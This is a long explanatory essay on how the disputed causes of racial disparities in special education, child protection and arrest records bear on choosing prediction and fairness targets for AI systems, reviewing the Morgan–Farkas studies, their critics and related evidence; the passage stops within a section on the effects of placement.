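# Choosing a fairness target for AI when the cause of past group disparities is disputed

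## How one disparity can support opposite conclusions

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer systems that make or inform decisions treat different groups of people. According to Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, the field grew out of the recognition that a model built only for accuracy can systematically disadvantage some groups. Many of these models learn from records of past human decisions. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) list pretrial detention, child maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility among the areas where officials already use model predictions.

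In the United States those records often differ by race. Schools in the mid-2010s identified Black children as having disabilities about 40% more often than their peers, according to *Policymakers cannot ignore the overrepresentation of black students in special education*, a commentary from the research organisation Child Trends. Police arrest African Americans for serious felonies at higher rates than they arrest white people, as the National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) documents. A disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of a recorded decision or outcome, whatever its cause. Experts disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what causes these disparities, and anyone who trains or audits an AI system on these records has to choose what the system should aim for before that dispute is settled.

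### A worked example

Take two groups of children, A and B, with 1,000 in each. Schools have identified 140 children in A as having a disability, and 100 in B. Nobody disputes those counts. The dispute is about how many children actually have a disability. Call that number the true need, and call the schools' labels the record. To keep things simple, assume that schools have got B's total right, so that 100 children in B have a true need and 100 have a label. That leaves A:

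| Children in A with a true need | Children in A with a label | The record for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | overstated by 40 |
| 140 | 140 | accurate |
| 180 | 140 | understated by 40 |

If 100 children in A truly need help, at least 40 children there are wrongly labeled. If 180 do, at least 40 who need help are not getting it, even though A already has the higher rate. So from the same counts, one reformer could want fewer labels in A and another could want more, and they could not determine who was right from the ratio of 1.4.

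Over-representation is different from over-identification. Group A is over-represented because it is half of the population but 58% of the children with labels (140 of 240), and this holds in every row of the table. Over-identification means labelling children who lack the true need, and nobody can establish it from the record alone. Under-identification, the opposite error, means failing to label children who have the need. Child Trends also distinguishes over-representation from over-identification, and notes that the main US special education law, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), has separate provisions for the two problems. In Education Next's *Race, Poverty, and Interpreting Overrepresentation in Special Education*, the public policy scholar Nora Gordon explains that showing Black students are more likely to be in special education does not show that they are too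 likely to be there.

The example is simplified. A's record can be overstated even if the two groups' needs differ. If 120 children in A have a true need, the record is 20 too high and the other 20 of the gap is real. The example also assumes that B's record is accurate. If true need is instead 140 in both groups, A's record is accurate and the whole gap comes from 40 children in B whom schools have missed. This matters in practice because researchers often use the rate for white children as the benchmark, and nobody has shown that that rate is right. In Gordon's view, no one knows the "right" level of identification.

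Accurate totals can also hide errors about individuals. Schools could label 140 children in A, and 140 could have a true need, but 30 of the labels could still go to the wrong children while 30 children with a true need got none. The National Research Council's *Minority Students in Special and Gifted Education* (2002) judged that the evidence on racial bias in referral was not straightforward, but answered "no" to the question of whether schools were picking out the right students.

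### Three factual claims and their defenders

Each row of the table corresponds to a claim that serious people make about real records: that they overstate, match, or understate a group's true need.

Child protection is the clearest example of this dispute. The official rate of confirmed maltreatment was 1.84 times as high for Black children as for white children. *Racial Bias in Child Protection* (Drake et al., 2011) diagrams the two leading explanations, either of which fits that figure. In the risk model, Black families face more poverty, which raises actual maltreatment, and the official figures reflect the increase. In the bias model, protective factors in Black families offset the extra poverty, so actual maltreatment is equal across groups, but biased reporting inflates the official figures.

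The team had no reliable count of actual maltreatment to compare with the official rate, so they compared the official disparity with disparities in harms that a biased reporter could hardly distort. Infant mortality was 2.37 times as high for Black children, low birthweight was 1.92 times as common and very early birth was 2.56 times as common. The official maltreatment ratio was no higher than these, so the team concluded that the data favoured the risk model, but allowed that some bias could still exist.

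How much this shows depends on whether infant deaths are a good stand-in for maltreatment, and the study's figures for Hispanic children show that the choice of stand-in can change the conclusion. Hispanic families were 2.70 times as likely as white families to be poor, yet infant mortality was only 1.05 times as high and confirmed maltreatment 1.13 times as high. Someone who estimated true need from poverty would have concluded that agencies were missing large numbers of Hispanic children, while someone who used infant mortality would have thought the record about right.

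Doctors have argued that the record overstates the disparity. Shapiro, Preer and Kistin (2024), in *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine*, object that clinicians evaluate and report Black and Native American children more often although race does not independently change a child's risk of abuse. This is compatible with the 2011 study, because Shapiro and colleagues are comparing children who are otherwise alike, while that study compared whole populations. If poverty raises risk and Black children are more likely to be poor, then Black children as a group can have a higher rate of maltreatment even though race adds no risk once poverty is equal. A clinic could also treat two similar children differently even if the national totals for each group are roughly right.

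In special education, the dispute is often between the first and third rows. The review *Are Black Children Disproportionately Overrepresented in Special Education* found almost no evidence of over-representation in the studies it judged strongest, which compared individual children and accounted for their school achievement. The review interprets this pattern as under-representation. In policing, one answer may not hold even for a single kind of record. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that the racial gap in an offender's chance of arrest for violent crime varied in size, and even direction, with the characteristics of the crime.

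These disputes last because the rate that would settle them, the rate at which a group's children suffer or face maltreatment, is "unobservable", as Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) put it in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*. Every study therefore has to use a substitute.

### Whether a real difference is also an unjust one

Even if true need in A is 140 or 180, we can't conclude that the system has done nothing wrong, because the table doesn't show why A's children have more need than B's.

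The National Research Council's committee gave a "definitive" yes when asked whether special needs were more common in some racial and ethnic groups. The reasons it listed were poverty, poor nutrition, low birthweight, and exposure to lead, alcohol and tobacco early in development. It also found that schooling made things worse, because schools with many low-income minority children were less likely to have well-trained, experienced teachers. Someone who accepts these findings can hold both that the record is accurate and that the difference is unjust.

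Mitchell and colleagues call the two complaints statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. Societal bias is present when the data accurately describe a world that is objectionable. In their example, a perfect measure of crime would have no statistical bias but would still have societal bias, because crime rates reflect social conditions and choices about what to define as a crime.

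People often hear a factual claim in this area as a claim about blame. Education Week's *Special Education* (2016) reported that research by Paul Morgan and George Farkas, the best-known proponents of the under-identification view, reminded some readers of old arguments that Black and brown students are inferior. Higher need caused by lead paint does not imply inferiority. Drake and colleagues evidently expected a similar misreading, since they state that finding that child protection reports are in line with other measures of risk would not justify inequity or inaction. Such a finding would shift attention to poverty, addiction treatment and under-resourced schools.

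The two disputes also call for different evidence. Better measurement could settle whether 100, 140 or 180 children in A have a disability, but deciding who is responsible for the number also takes causal history and moral argument. Some people accept that groups differ and still want decisions to treat them as equal. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe one reason for this, which is that decisions should not take a difference into account if it comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. They note that this position is mathematically indistinguishable from believing that the groups really are equal. People who think the record is right and people who think it is wrong may therefore both support a rule requiring equal rates.

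(The line between fact and responsibility does blur in one place, the definition of need. A child who cannot read because nobody taught her well certainly needs help. Whether she has a disability is another matter, and the National Research Council's committee admitted that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Count her, and true need in A goes up.)

### What a model takes from the record

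Designers of a system built on data like these choose a prediction target and a fairness target. The prediction target is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict, here the disability label. The fairness target is the condition the system's outputs must meet across groups. Designers usually argue about the fairness target, but they have already accepted a factual claim in choosing the prediction target.

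A model that learns the schools' record well will flag about 140 of the next 1,000 children in A and about 100 in B. The number flagged in A is 40 too many if true need is 100 in each group, but 40 too few if true need in A is 180. The model's measured accuracy will be the same in both cases, because the test labels come from the same record. By training the model to predict these labels, the designer has treated the record as accurate, probably without writing that down. Removing group membership from the inputs doesn't undo this, because the labels don't change and, as Ferrara notes, other features can stand in for group membership.

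The labels can be corrected first, but only by assuming which way they are wrong. Scaling A's rate down to 100 accepts the claim that the record overstates it, and scaling it up to 180 accepts the claim that the record understates it. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) criticizes existing methods for repairing labels because they have to assume each group's true rate, which can't be measured. It also observes that researchers commonly admit their labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

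Some records have this problem more than others. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that lenders have a record of the event they want to predict, failure to repay. Courts want to predict new crimes, but *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that developers use re-arrest because they cannot measure re-offending directly. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, members of that group will be more likely to be re-arrested than other people who are equally likely to re-offend. A model can then pass a fairness test on re-arrest but fail the same test on re-offending.

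*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows how far such a test can mislead. In experiments on software that outlines objects in pictures, the researchers had both clean and corrupted labels, whereas schools and courts have no clean labels for comparison. When the researchers raised the corruption level from 50% to 75% on one set of images, the performance gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the clean ones. Another kind of corruption exaggerated the gap, which was about 8 points against the corrupted labels and under 2 against the clean ones. Outlining pictures is very different from diagnosing children, but faulty labels can distort the measured gap in both.

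Three fairness targets dominate the literature. Demographic parity requires that each group receive the positive decision at the same rate. Equalized odds requires that each group receive the positive decision at the same rate among people whose recorded outcome is positive, and also among people whose recorded outcome is negative. Predictive parity requires that people given the same prediction have positive outcomes at the same rate in each group.

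Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, stress that "positive" in these tests means positive in the record, since a test cannot use a true need that nobody has measured. They argue that people with the same goal can therefore pick different tests, because they disagree about how the record relates to the truth.

### Help, burden or both

Special education, child protection and policing raise the same question because their records depend on an official's judgement as well as the underlying condition. The National Research Council found no marked racial disproportion among children identified as deaf, blind or physically impaired, which are conditions that a doctor typically diagnoses and that people can see outside school. It did find disproportion in mild intellectual disability, emotional disturbance and, to a lesser extent, learning disability, where a teacher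 usually notices the problem first and no test confirms an organic cause. Similarly, an arrest requires both an offence and an officer who notices it and acts.

The three fields differ in what identification does to a person. In special education, the label gives a child a legal right to extra support, but it may also lower what teachers and classmates expect of her. Elizabeth Harry, a professor of special education, told Education Week that she wanted children to have the services they need without a category that marks them as intrinsically deficient. Gordon observes that the under-identification of Black students looks deeply troubling to people who see special education as a service, and less so to those who see it as stigmatising and punitive. So two readers could agree that true need in A is 180 and still disagree about whether the 40 missing labels are a loss.

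In child protection, an intervention can help one person and burden another. An investigation may protect a child, but it intrudes on the parents whether or not they have done anything wrong. Removal can rescue a child from danger, but if her home was safe, it harms her as well as her family.

Being stopped or arrested by police is nearly always a burden on the person identified, and any benefit goes to somebody else. But police can also err by doing too little for victims, who are unevenly distributed across groups. In 2015, Black men in the United States were killed in homicides at 9.8 times the rate of white men, according to the National Academies. Fogliato and colleagues found lower arrest rates for some violent crimes in places where more of the offenders were Black. One explanation they offer is that police put fewer resources into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black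 victims. If they are right, arrest counts in those places are low partly because police left crimes unsolved.

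## Special education: what adjusted comparisons show

An American child usually gets a disability label in stages. Someone, often her classroom teacher, refers her for evaluation. The school evaluates her, and a team decides whether she is eligible for special education, under which category, and how much of her day she will spend outside ordinary classrooms. If she qualifies, she receives an Individualized Education Program (IEP), a written plan of services, and researchers typically count children with an IEP as identified. Turner and Jackson (2026), in *Federal Oversight of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education*, argue that racial differences can enter at each stage, because unequal conditions affect what children need, school routines affect which concerns lead to referrals, and personal judgement affects the remaining decisions.

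The complaint that schools label too many Black children as disabled dates from the 1960s. In a 1968 article, Lloyd Dunn asked whether much of the special education given to "mildly retarded" children was justifiable. The federal Office for Civil Rights began tracking racial disparities in special education that year. Black students have been over-represented since then, Smith, Muniz and Fuller (2025) report in *Why Tracking Racial Disparities in Special Education Still Matters*. Since 2004, two years after the National Research Council's report, federal policy has required states to monitor the disparity.

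In 2022–23, Black students were still more likely than White students to receive services under IDEA (18.9% versus 15.6%), according to figures quoted in *IDEA-Aligned Estimates of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education versus Conventional Approaches* (Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish, 2026). Family income doesn't fully account for the gap. Turner and Jackson describe an analysis of about 4.5 million students in three states in which, among students who were not poor, Black students were about twice as likely as White students to have a label of emotional disturbance or intellectual disability.

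These figures compare whole groups, so they can't show whether schools treat similar children differently. To study that, researchers use adjusted comparisons, which statistically hold other measured characteristics equal. In the best-known adjusted comparisons, the disparity between groups runs in the opposite direction.

### The kindergarten class of 1998

*Minorities Are Disproportionately Underrepresented in Special Education* (Morgan, Farkas and colleagues, 2015) used data from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, a federal survey that followed a nationally representative group of children from kindergarten in 1998–99 to the end of eighth grade. The paper's sample had 20,100 children. At five points, special education teachers reported which disability each identified child was receiving services for.

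The team fitted a separate hazard model for each of five disabilities. Each model estimates the chance, at each survey, that a child who does not yet have that disability label receives it. Once a child had a speech label, for example, the team dropped her from later rounds of the speech model but kept her in the other four.

They ran each model twice, first with only race and time. The second version added sex, age, birthweight, the mother's age and marital status, health insurance, language spoken at home, state, and a measure of socioeconomic status based on the parents' education, occupations and income. It also added three measures that changed as the child grew: average reading and maths score, teachers' ratings of how often the child acted out, and teachers' ratings of the child's learning habits.

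The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a ratio of 0.42 means that a Black child's odds of getting the label were 42% of a White child's.

| Disability | Share of all children identified | Black–White odds ratio, race and time only | Black–White odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning disability | 6.3% | 0.86 | 0.42 |
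| Speech or language impairment | 6.4% | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Intellectual disability | 0.7% | 1.49 | 0.43 |
| Health impairment (including ADHD) | 1.0% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Emotional disturbance | 0.7% | 1.17 | 0.36 |

All five adjusted ratios are statistically significant. Of the unadjusted ratios, only the one for speech is significant, and it is below 1. The pattern for Hispanic children was similar but mostly weaker, with adjusted ratios of 0.71 for learning disabilities and 0.27 for health impairments.

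In absolute terms the differences are modest, because each label is uncommon. By the end of eighth grade, the adjusted model has 5.1% of White children and 3.3% of otherwise similar Black children with a learning disability label. (The ratio of those two percentages is about 0.65, a good deal milder than 0.42, and the article does not reconcile them.)

Morgan and colleagues concluded that schools were under-identifying minority children, and that federal policy aimed at over-representation might be keeping some of them from help they were entitled to. They suggested stigma, language barriers and poorer access to doctors as possible causes. They thought it less likely that schools were over-identifying White children, because earlier research had found that symptoms of disability were, if anything, more common among minority children.

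A child who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had 77% lower odds of a learning disability label and 97% lower odds of an intellectual disability label. Once the model included scores and behaviour, socioeconomic status had a significant effect only on health impairments. According to Education Next, an earlier study of the same cohort by Hibel, Farkas and Morgan added the controls one at a time. With only race and sex in the model, Black children were more likely than White children to be in special education. Adding socioeconomic status removed the difference, and Black children became less likely to be identified only after the researchers added a test score.

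### The objections of 2016 and the larger samples

Skiba, Artiles and colleagues (2016), in *Risks and Consequences of Oversimplifying Educational Inequities*, argued that the sample was a poor basis for the claim, that neither earlier research nor the team's own analyses supported it well enough, and that the team had ignored how complicated disproportionality is. Morgan and Farkas (2016), in *Are We Helping All the Children*, replied that all the critiques they had received were unsound, and offered further evidence that the result was robust.

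The objection about sampling had some merit. Hibel's team had put the raw Black–White odds ratio in this cohort at 1.25 for any disability, while the 2015 models showed no odds ratio significantly above 1 for any single disability, so the starting estimate evidently depended on which children and which labels a researcher counted. But Morgan, Farkas and colleagues (2017), in *Replicated Evidence of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Disability Identification*, found the same adjusted result in three much larger samples, of 183,570, 165,540 and 48,560 students. Among children who were similar in achievement, poverty, sex and English-learner status, and in some models attended the same school, White children were again more likely to have a disability label. Education Next lists two further national surveys with the same pattern.

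The 2017 study also included simple tables that use no regression, so the large gaps they show don't depend on the choice of statistical model. Education Week (2017) reported that among fourth-graders whose reading scores were in the lowest tenth nationally, 74% of White students were in special education, compared with 44% of Black students. The figure was 43% for Hispanic students and 34% for Asian students. In the next tenth up, 34% of White students and 12% of Black students were in special education, according to an article by Farkas and Morgan in the sociology magazine Contexts.

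As for earlier research, some of it did point the other way. Sullivan and Bal studied about 18,000 students in one Midwestern city district and found that Black students remained more likely to be identified after adjustment for socioeconomic status. Education Next adds that they did not include achievement. So the two camps may disagree less about the facts than about whether to compare children with equal test scores. (Not entirely: in the national data behind the 2017 study, Souto-Maior and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.84 after adjustment for sex, poverty and English-learner status alone.)

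The complaint about complexity is harder to test, but part of it applies directly to the 2015 models, which controlled for teachers' ratings of behaviour. Turner and Jackson cite an experiment in which teachers read about a student who misbehaved twice, and were more inclined to see a pattern when they believed the student was Black. If teachers rate Black children more harshly in general, then a White child with the same rating as a Black child behaves worse, and a fair school would label White children more often than Black children with the same ratings.

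### Why equal scores need not mean equal need

Test scores raise the same difficulty. Under IDEA, a school team can find a specific learning disability, the most common category, only if it establishes that a child's achievement is low and rules out certain other explanations, including inadequate instruction, limited English and socioeconomic disadvantage. So a child who can't read only because nobody taught her properly does not have a learning disability under that law. Shores and Souto-Maior (2026), in *Title I and IDEA as Complementary Federal Responses*, assign her instead to Title I, which they describe as a programme for addressing low achievement caused by lack of opportunity.

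A disability can lower a child's test score, and so can a bad school, so the score alone doesn't show which is the cause. Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 children each, that 100 in each group have a disability, and that schools label exactly those 100. All of the children with disabilities score low, but 270 poorly taught children without disabilities in A and 90 in B also score low.

| | Group A | Group B |
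|---|---|---|
| Children with a disability, all of them labelled | 100 | 100 |
| Children with low scores | 370 | 190 |
| Share of low scorers who have a label | 27% | 53% |

Among low scorers, schools label A's children about half as often as B's, even though these schools have made no mistakes.

But the same table also fits a different explanation. If a low score signals a disability as often in A as in B, then about 195 of A's low scorers have one, and schools have missed 95 of them. Both explanations produce the same scores and labels, so no analysis of that data alone can show which is correct. Requiring a screening model to flag low scorers at the same rate in both groups would add about 95 children in A. Those added flags would all be wrong under the first explanation but could all be right under the second.

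### The ideal regression and the usual one

Souto-Maior and colleagues work this out for regressions like those of Morgan's team, developing an argument that they had made in *The Correlated Proxy Problem* (2025). Ideally, they write, a researcher would observe each child's true need, with need defined as IDEA defines it, and would fit

label = a + b × Black + c × need + error.

Here b is the difference in the chance of an IEP between Black and White children with the same need, which is what everyone in this dispute wants to know. If b is zero, schools treat equal need equally. But nobody observes need, so the usual study substitutes socioeconomic status and a test score:

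label = a* + b* × Black + d × status + f × score + error.

The study then reports b* as if it were b. To see when that is legitimate, split need into the part that status and score predict and the part left over. The two coefficients agree if, among children with the same status and score, the leftover need has nothing to do with race. Otherwise they differ by

b* − b = c × Cov(R, N) / Var(R),

where N is the leftover need and R is the part of the race variable that status and score don't predict. (The full expression has a second term for other errors in the ideal regression, which the paper sets aside.)

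The direction of the bias depends on the sign of the covariance. If Black children have had worse schooling than White children of the same status, then more of a Black child's low score comes from schooling, and less from disability, than for a White child with the same score. Her need is therefore lower than her score suggests. The covariance is then negative, b* falls below b, and a school that treats everyone alike appears to neglect Black children. This is called included-variable bias because the distortion comes from including a factor, rather than from omitting one, which is researchers' usual concern.

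b* equals b only if any Black–White score gap that remains among children of equal status comes entirely from a difference in disability, and not from segregated schools, weaker teaching or anything else that status doesn't capture. I think many people who accept the finding of under-identification would be uneasy about that premise.

 Souto-Maior and colleagues make the same observation about researchers who use the method.

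### Two extremes and the cases between them

How bad the problem is depends partly on how much of the score gap socioeconomic status explains. If it explains the whole gap, Black and White children of equal status have equal average scores. Adding the score then doesn't change b*, and the bias described above disappears. Even then, b* equals b only if the two groups also have equal need at each level of status, because one group could have more disability but better teaching and still score the same as the other.

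At the other extreme, status explains none of the gap. The score is then the only proxy for need, and any part of the gap that comes from unequal schooling is counted as disability, which can create a large bias in the estimate.

In the studies that Souto-Maior and colleagues collect, between 33% and 71% of the Black–White achievement gap remains after adjustment for status or early environment. They calculate that for disability to explain all of a remaining fifth-grade gap of 0.56 standard deviations, it would have to be about 47 percentage points more common among Black children. They get this figure by dividing 0.56 by 1.2, the achievement gap in standard deviations between students with and without disabilities.

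That calculation treats the 0.56 as standard deviations, but the paper's table gives it in "education-scaled years". The 1.2 refers to reading, so the matching figure is the table's remaining gap for fifth-grade reading, 0.33 standard deviations, which gives about 28 points instead of 47. That is still more than eight times the 3.3-point difference in IEP rates. Those rates are only a rough measure of disability, since they come from the disputed record, but a 28-point difference in disability is very hard to believe. So disability almost certainly doesn't explain the whole remaining gap, though it may well explain some of it.

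Socioeconomic status is also an awkward control because income can affect both need and who gets which kind of support. The Census Bureau's *School-Based Disability Identification Varies by Student Family Income* found that students in the top income percentiles were twice as likely to have 504 plans, a separate form of disability support, but less likely to receive special education. It concludes that need alone can't account for both patterns.

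### What the simulation shows

To see how large the bias could get, Souto-Maior and colleagues simulated fair schools. Each data set has 20,000 students, a quarter of them Black, and 15% of students have a true need regardless of race or socioeconomic status. Labels depend only on need and chance, so the correct value of b is zero. Black students have lower socioeconomic status on average, and half a unit less opportunity than White students of the same status. Opportunity raises scores and disability lowers them.

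Across 500 such data sets, the usual regression gave an average shortfall of about three percentage points for Black students (a coefficient of −0.03). In the settings the team considers realistic, the shortfall was roughly two to four points. It shrank to almost nothing when status captured all of the racial difference in opportunity, or when scores carried no information about disability.

Among simulated students of the same race and status, a score one unit higher goes with about 0.06 less need. Black students score half a unit lower than White students of the same status, purely because they have had less opportunity. Inferring need from scores therefore overstates their need by 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03. When schools correctly don't label them more often, the estimate comes out 0.03 too low, which explains the −0.03.

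Standard robustness checks don't catch this bias. Morgan had defended his results in 2021 with E-values, which measure how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be related to both race and labelling to explain a result away. But the bias in the simulations didn't come from a missing variable, and the E-values tended to be highest where the bias was worst.

The paper also claims, on weaker evidence, that the bias is large enough to account fully for the under-identification that earlier studies reported. The published estimates it cites, including one from Florida birth records, adjust for family background but not for achievement, so controlling for test scores can't have produced them. And a drop from 15% to 12% is an odds ratio of about 0.77, much milder than the 0.23 to 0.43 that Morgan's team found in 2015. A stronger version of the same mechanism could produce ratios that low,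 as in the example of groups A and B, where the odds ratio among low scorers is 0.33 although the schools made no errors. But nobody has shown that real differences in opportunity are that large.

The result also depends on the assumption that need is equally common among Black and White students of the same status. If need were about three percentage points more common among the Black students, the expectation based on scores would be about right and the bias would disappear. If the difference were larger, the usual regression would understate how many Black children schools miss. The National Research Council did find disability more common in some groups, but it is unclear how much of that difference remains among children of equal status.

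An appendix to the paper lets need vary with socioeconomic status and reports that the bias grows. However, it emphasises positive correlations, which in its equations mean that richer children have more disability. According to the paper, poorer children are likely to have more, because of lead paint and air pollution. With the sign reversed, the same equations move the estimate back towards zero.

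### What remains open

Souto-Maior and colleagues say that the existing evidence is compatible with equal treatment but can't rule out that schools over-identify Black children, and that the true value of b is unresolved. They also explain why over-identification would be hard to reconcile with the published results. Some unmeasured factor would have to lower Black children's scores while making an IEP more likely. The usual measures of disadvantage are associated with lower scores but, in their account, work against Black children's identification once researchers hold them equal.

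 Lead exposure is their example of a factor that might do this, and they regard the assumption as a demanding one.

Morgan and his co-authors appear not to have published a reply to the February 2026 paper. Morgan had responded to earlier critics a month before it came out, in an interview with Waitoller (2026), *The Disproportionality Series Part 1*. He insisted on comparing similarly situated children and argued that sweeping claims of systemic bias have little empirical support. In June, Morgan and Eric Hengyu Hu published *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Learning Disabilities Identification in U.S. Elementary Schools* (2026). According to the University at Albany, they analysed national data from 2003 to 2022 and found that under-identification of learning disabilities among students of color had narrowed but persisted, with no sign of over-identification. If those comparisons hold test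 scores equal, as the 2017 study did, the February objection applies to them too.

The objection applies most clearly to learning disabilities. The paper takes its definition of need from a regulation that covers those disabilities, but applies it to special education in general. Morgan's team found adjusted gaps just as wide for speech and health impairments, where it is less clear that poor schooling should count against a child having the condition.

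Better measures of need would help both sides. Souto-Maior and colleagues suggest clinical diagnoses and early developmental assessments, which depend less on how well a school has taught the child. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers can describe the same child to different teachers and change only the child's apparent race. In one by Rachel Fish, teachers were more likely to recommend White students for evaluation of academic difficulties and Black students for evaluation of behaviour. The study was small and covered only the first stage of the process, but if schools generally act this way, they could be missing learning disabilities in Black children and labelling too many of them as emotionally disturbed.

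## Special education: birth records, school composition and the effects of placement

In *School Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education Identification*, Elder, Figlio and colleagues (2019) predicted children's need for special education from birth certificates, which are recorded before a child starts school. Their main analysis left out test scores, which a bad school can lower. They linked Florida birth certificates from 1992 to 2002 to the state's school records, and compared the disability labels of 869,000 children in kindergarten and fourth grade. The certificates cover birth weight, length of pregnancy, complications and congenital conditions, as well as the mother's health, age, education and marital status.

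### Need as predicted from birth

The method, a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, splits a gap between two groups into a part that measured characteristics explain and a part that they don't. The team first fitted a model to White children only, to estimate how birth circumstances relate to a White child's chance of having a label. They then put each Black child's birth circumstances into that model. The average result is the share of Black children who would have a label if schools labelled them at the same rate as White children with similar starts in life. The gap then splits as follows:

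Black rate − White rate = (Black rate − predicted Black rate) + (predicted Black rate − White rate)

For fourth grade, Education Next's *Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education*, an article by the same team, gives a Black rate of 15.7%, a White rate of 15.2% and a predicted Black rate of 18.1%. In percentage points, that is

0.5 = −2.4 + 2.9.

Health and family circumstances at birth predicted a special education rate for Black children 2.9 percentage points above the rate for White children. The actual rate was only half a point above, which is 2.4 points, or 13%, below the prediction. Hispanic children had a rate of 13.7%, compared with a predicted 14.8%, a shortfall that the team puts at 8%. The shortfalls were larger in kindergarten (27% for Black children).

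This model avoids the bias that test-score controls can introduce. When the team added third-grade scores, the predicted rate for Black children in the most heavily minority schools rose from about 18% to about 22%. If poor teaching caused part of the low scores, some of that four-point increase does not reflect disability. The team left scores out of this model for a different reason. Special education may itself raise a child's scores, so a score from after placement is partly a result of the placement.

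Birth records miss what happens later, such as lead exposure at age two or a family's loss of income when the child is four. Elder and colleagues mention that after a birth outside marriage, White and Hispanic parents are more than twice as likely as Black parents to marry within three years, so families who looked alike at the birth may soon differ. If later harms fall more heavily on Black children, their true rate of need is above 18.1% and the shortfall is larger than estimated.

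The prediction also assumes that a given birth weight or level of maternal education signals the same amount of disability in every group. If low birth weight signals less disability among Black babies than among White ones, 18.1% is too high. And because the model is fitted to White children's labels, its estimates of true need include any mistakes schools make in labeling White children. The team reran the analysis with Black and then Hispanic children as the baseline. The estimated levels shifted somewhat, but the pattern across kinds of school hardly changed, so that pattern is probably more reliable than the 13%.

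### Opposite gaps in different schools

Black fourth-graders were 3.8 percentage points more likely to have a special education label than similar White children in schools where fewer than 10% of the kindergarten class were Black or Hispanic, but 5.3 points less likely in schools where more than 90% were. The difference changed direction at a Black and Hispanic share of roughly 40%. Over the same range of schools, the rate for Hispanic children went from 2.0 points above the predicted rate to 2.0 points below it, while the gap between actual and predicted rates for White children varied little.

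Elder and colleagues call this over-identification in mostly White schools and under-identification in mostly minority ones, but the figures show only that identification rates were higher or lower than predicted.

Whether Black children were identified more or less often than predicted also depended on the disability. They were identified less often for learning disabilities and speech impairments, but far more often for intellectual disability, where the unexplained excess was 44% of their actual rate. Much of the variation across schools came from learning disabilities, whose diagnosis relies heavily on judgement. There was little sign of this variation for autism and physical disabilities, where diagnosis relies less on judgement.

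In *The Intersection of Race/Ethnicity, Gender and Exceptionality*, Fish (2015) found a similar pattern in Wisconsin's school records. Students of color with more classmates of their own race were less likely to be in special education, except under the label of intellectual disability.

Parents might choose a school because of a child's disability, so Elder's team replaced each child's actual school with the typical mix of schools for the zip code where the child was born. The pattern for Black children remained. It also remained after the team removed the part of school composition that poverty and mothers' education could predict, although the pattern for Hispanic children then largely disappeared. If a shortage of money explained the pattern, gifted placements should also have fallen as the minority share rose, but they increased.

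Two main explanations remain. Teachers may judge a child against her classmates. The average Black student scored at about the 30th percentile of her school when few students there were minorities, and near the middle when almost all were. Alternatively, teachers may pay more attention to a child who looks different from her classmates. The team favours the second explanation partly because White children were slightly more likely to have a label in heavily minority schools, whereas the first would predict the reverse. But this is weak evidence, because the slight rise vanished in the analysis by birthplace.

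The excess in mostly White schools disappeared once the team added test scores to the prediction. Black children's rates were then below prediction across the whole range of schools, though they still sloped downward as schools became less White. Whether mostly White schools label too many Black children therefore depends on what a low score measures, which is also the point in dispute over Morgan's results.

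### The same child under different names

In Rachel Fish's first experiment, 70 teachers at 14 schools in a northeastern city read about fictional boys with academic difficulties, behavioural difficulties or signs of giftedness, according to New York University's *Race influences teachers' referrals to special and gifted education* (2016). Chalkbeat's *When is a student ‘gifted’ or ‘disabled’?* (2016) reports that Fish signalled race by naming the boys Jacob, Carlos or Demetrius. Teachers referred Black and Latino boys more readily than White boys for behavioural difficulties and less readily for academic ones. In practice, teachers start about 75% of referrals, and later testing usually confirms them.

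In Wisconsin, Fish replicated only half of that result. Teachers were again more willing to refer Black boys and Latino boys from non-immigrant families for moderate behaviour problems, but she found no significant difference by race for academic difficulties. She thinks the setting may explain the change, since most students in the first city's public schools were children of color.

Fish (2025) looked at school composition directly, using 369 descriptions rated by 276 teachers across 115 Wisconsin schools. Teachers saw White boys with academic difficulties as more likely to be disabled than other boys, but only in schools with more Black students. This fits the idea that a child who stands out gets noticed. But in schools with few White students, teachers were less likely to refer White girls than anyone else, which doesn't fit that idea.

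A teacher may respond differently to a pupil she has taught for months than to an imaginary boy described on one page. Fish allows that experience with real children could weaken or strengthen the bias. The experiments also can't show which decision was right. If a teacher refers Jacob but not Demetrius for the same reading trouble, she may have missed a disability in Demetrius or wrongly suspected one in Jacob.

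Specialists don't always agree on whether a student has an emotional disturbance. In *Consistently inconsistent*, Scardamalia, Bentley-Edwards and Grasty gave 179 school psychologists the same mock report and asked whether the student qualified as emotionally disturbed, and 56 said yes. With that much disagreement over a single report, it is hard to say what the true rate of emotional disturbance is.

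### What happened when Texas cut placements

How much a wrong decision harms a child depends on how the label affects her. Simple comparisons are of little use in measuring that effect, because children in special education were already struggling before they were placed. *How Effective Is Special Education?*, a synthesis of 44 studies, found mostly negative associations when researchers compared these children with children who had no disability. Comparisons with children who had disabilities but received no services produced different results, closer to those of stronger research designs.

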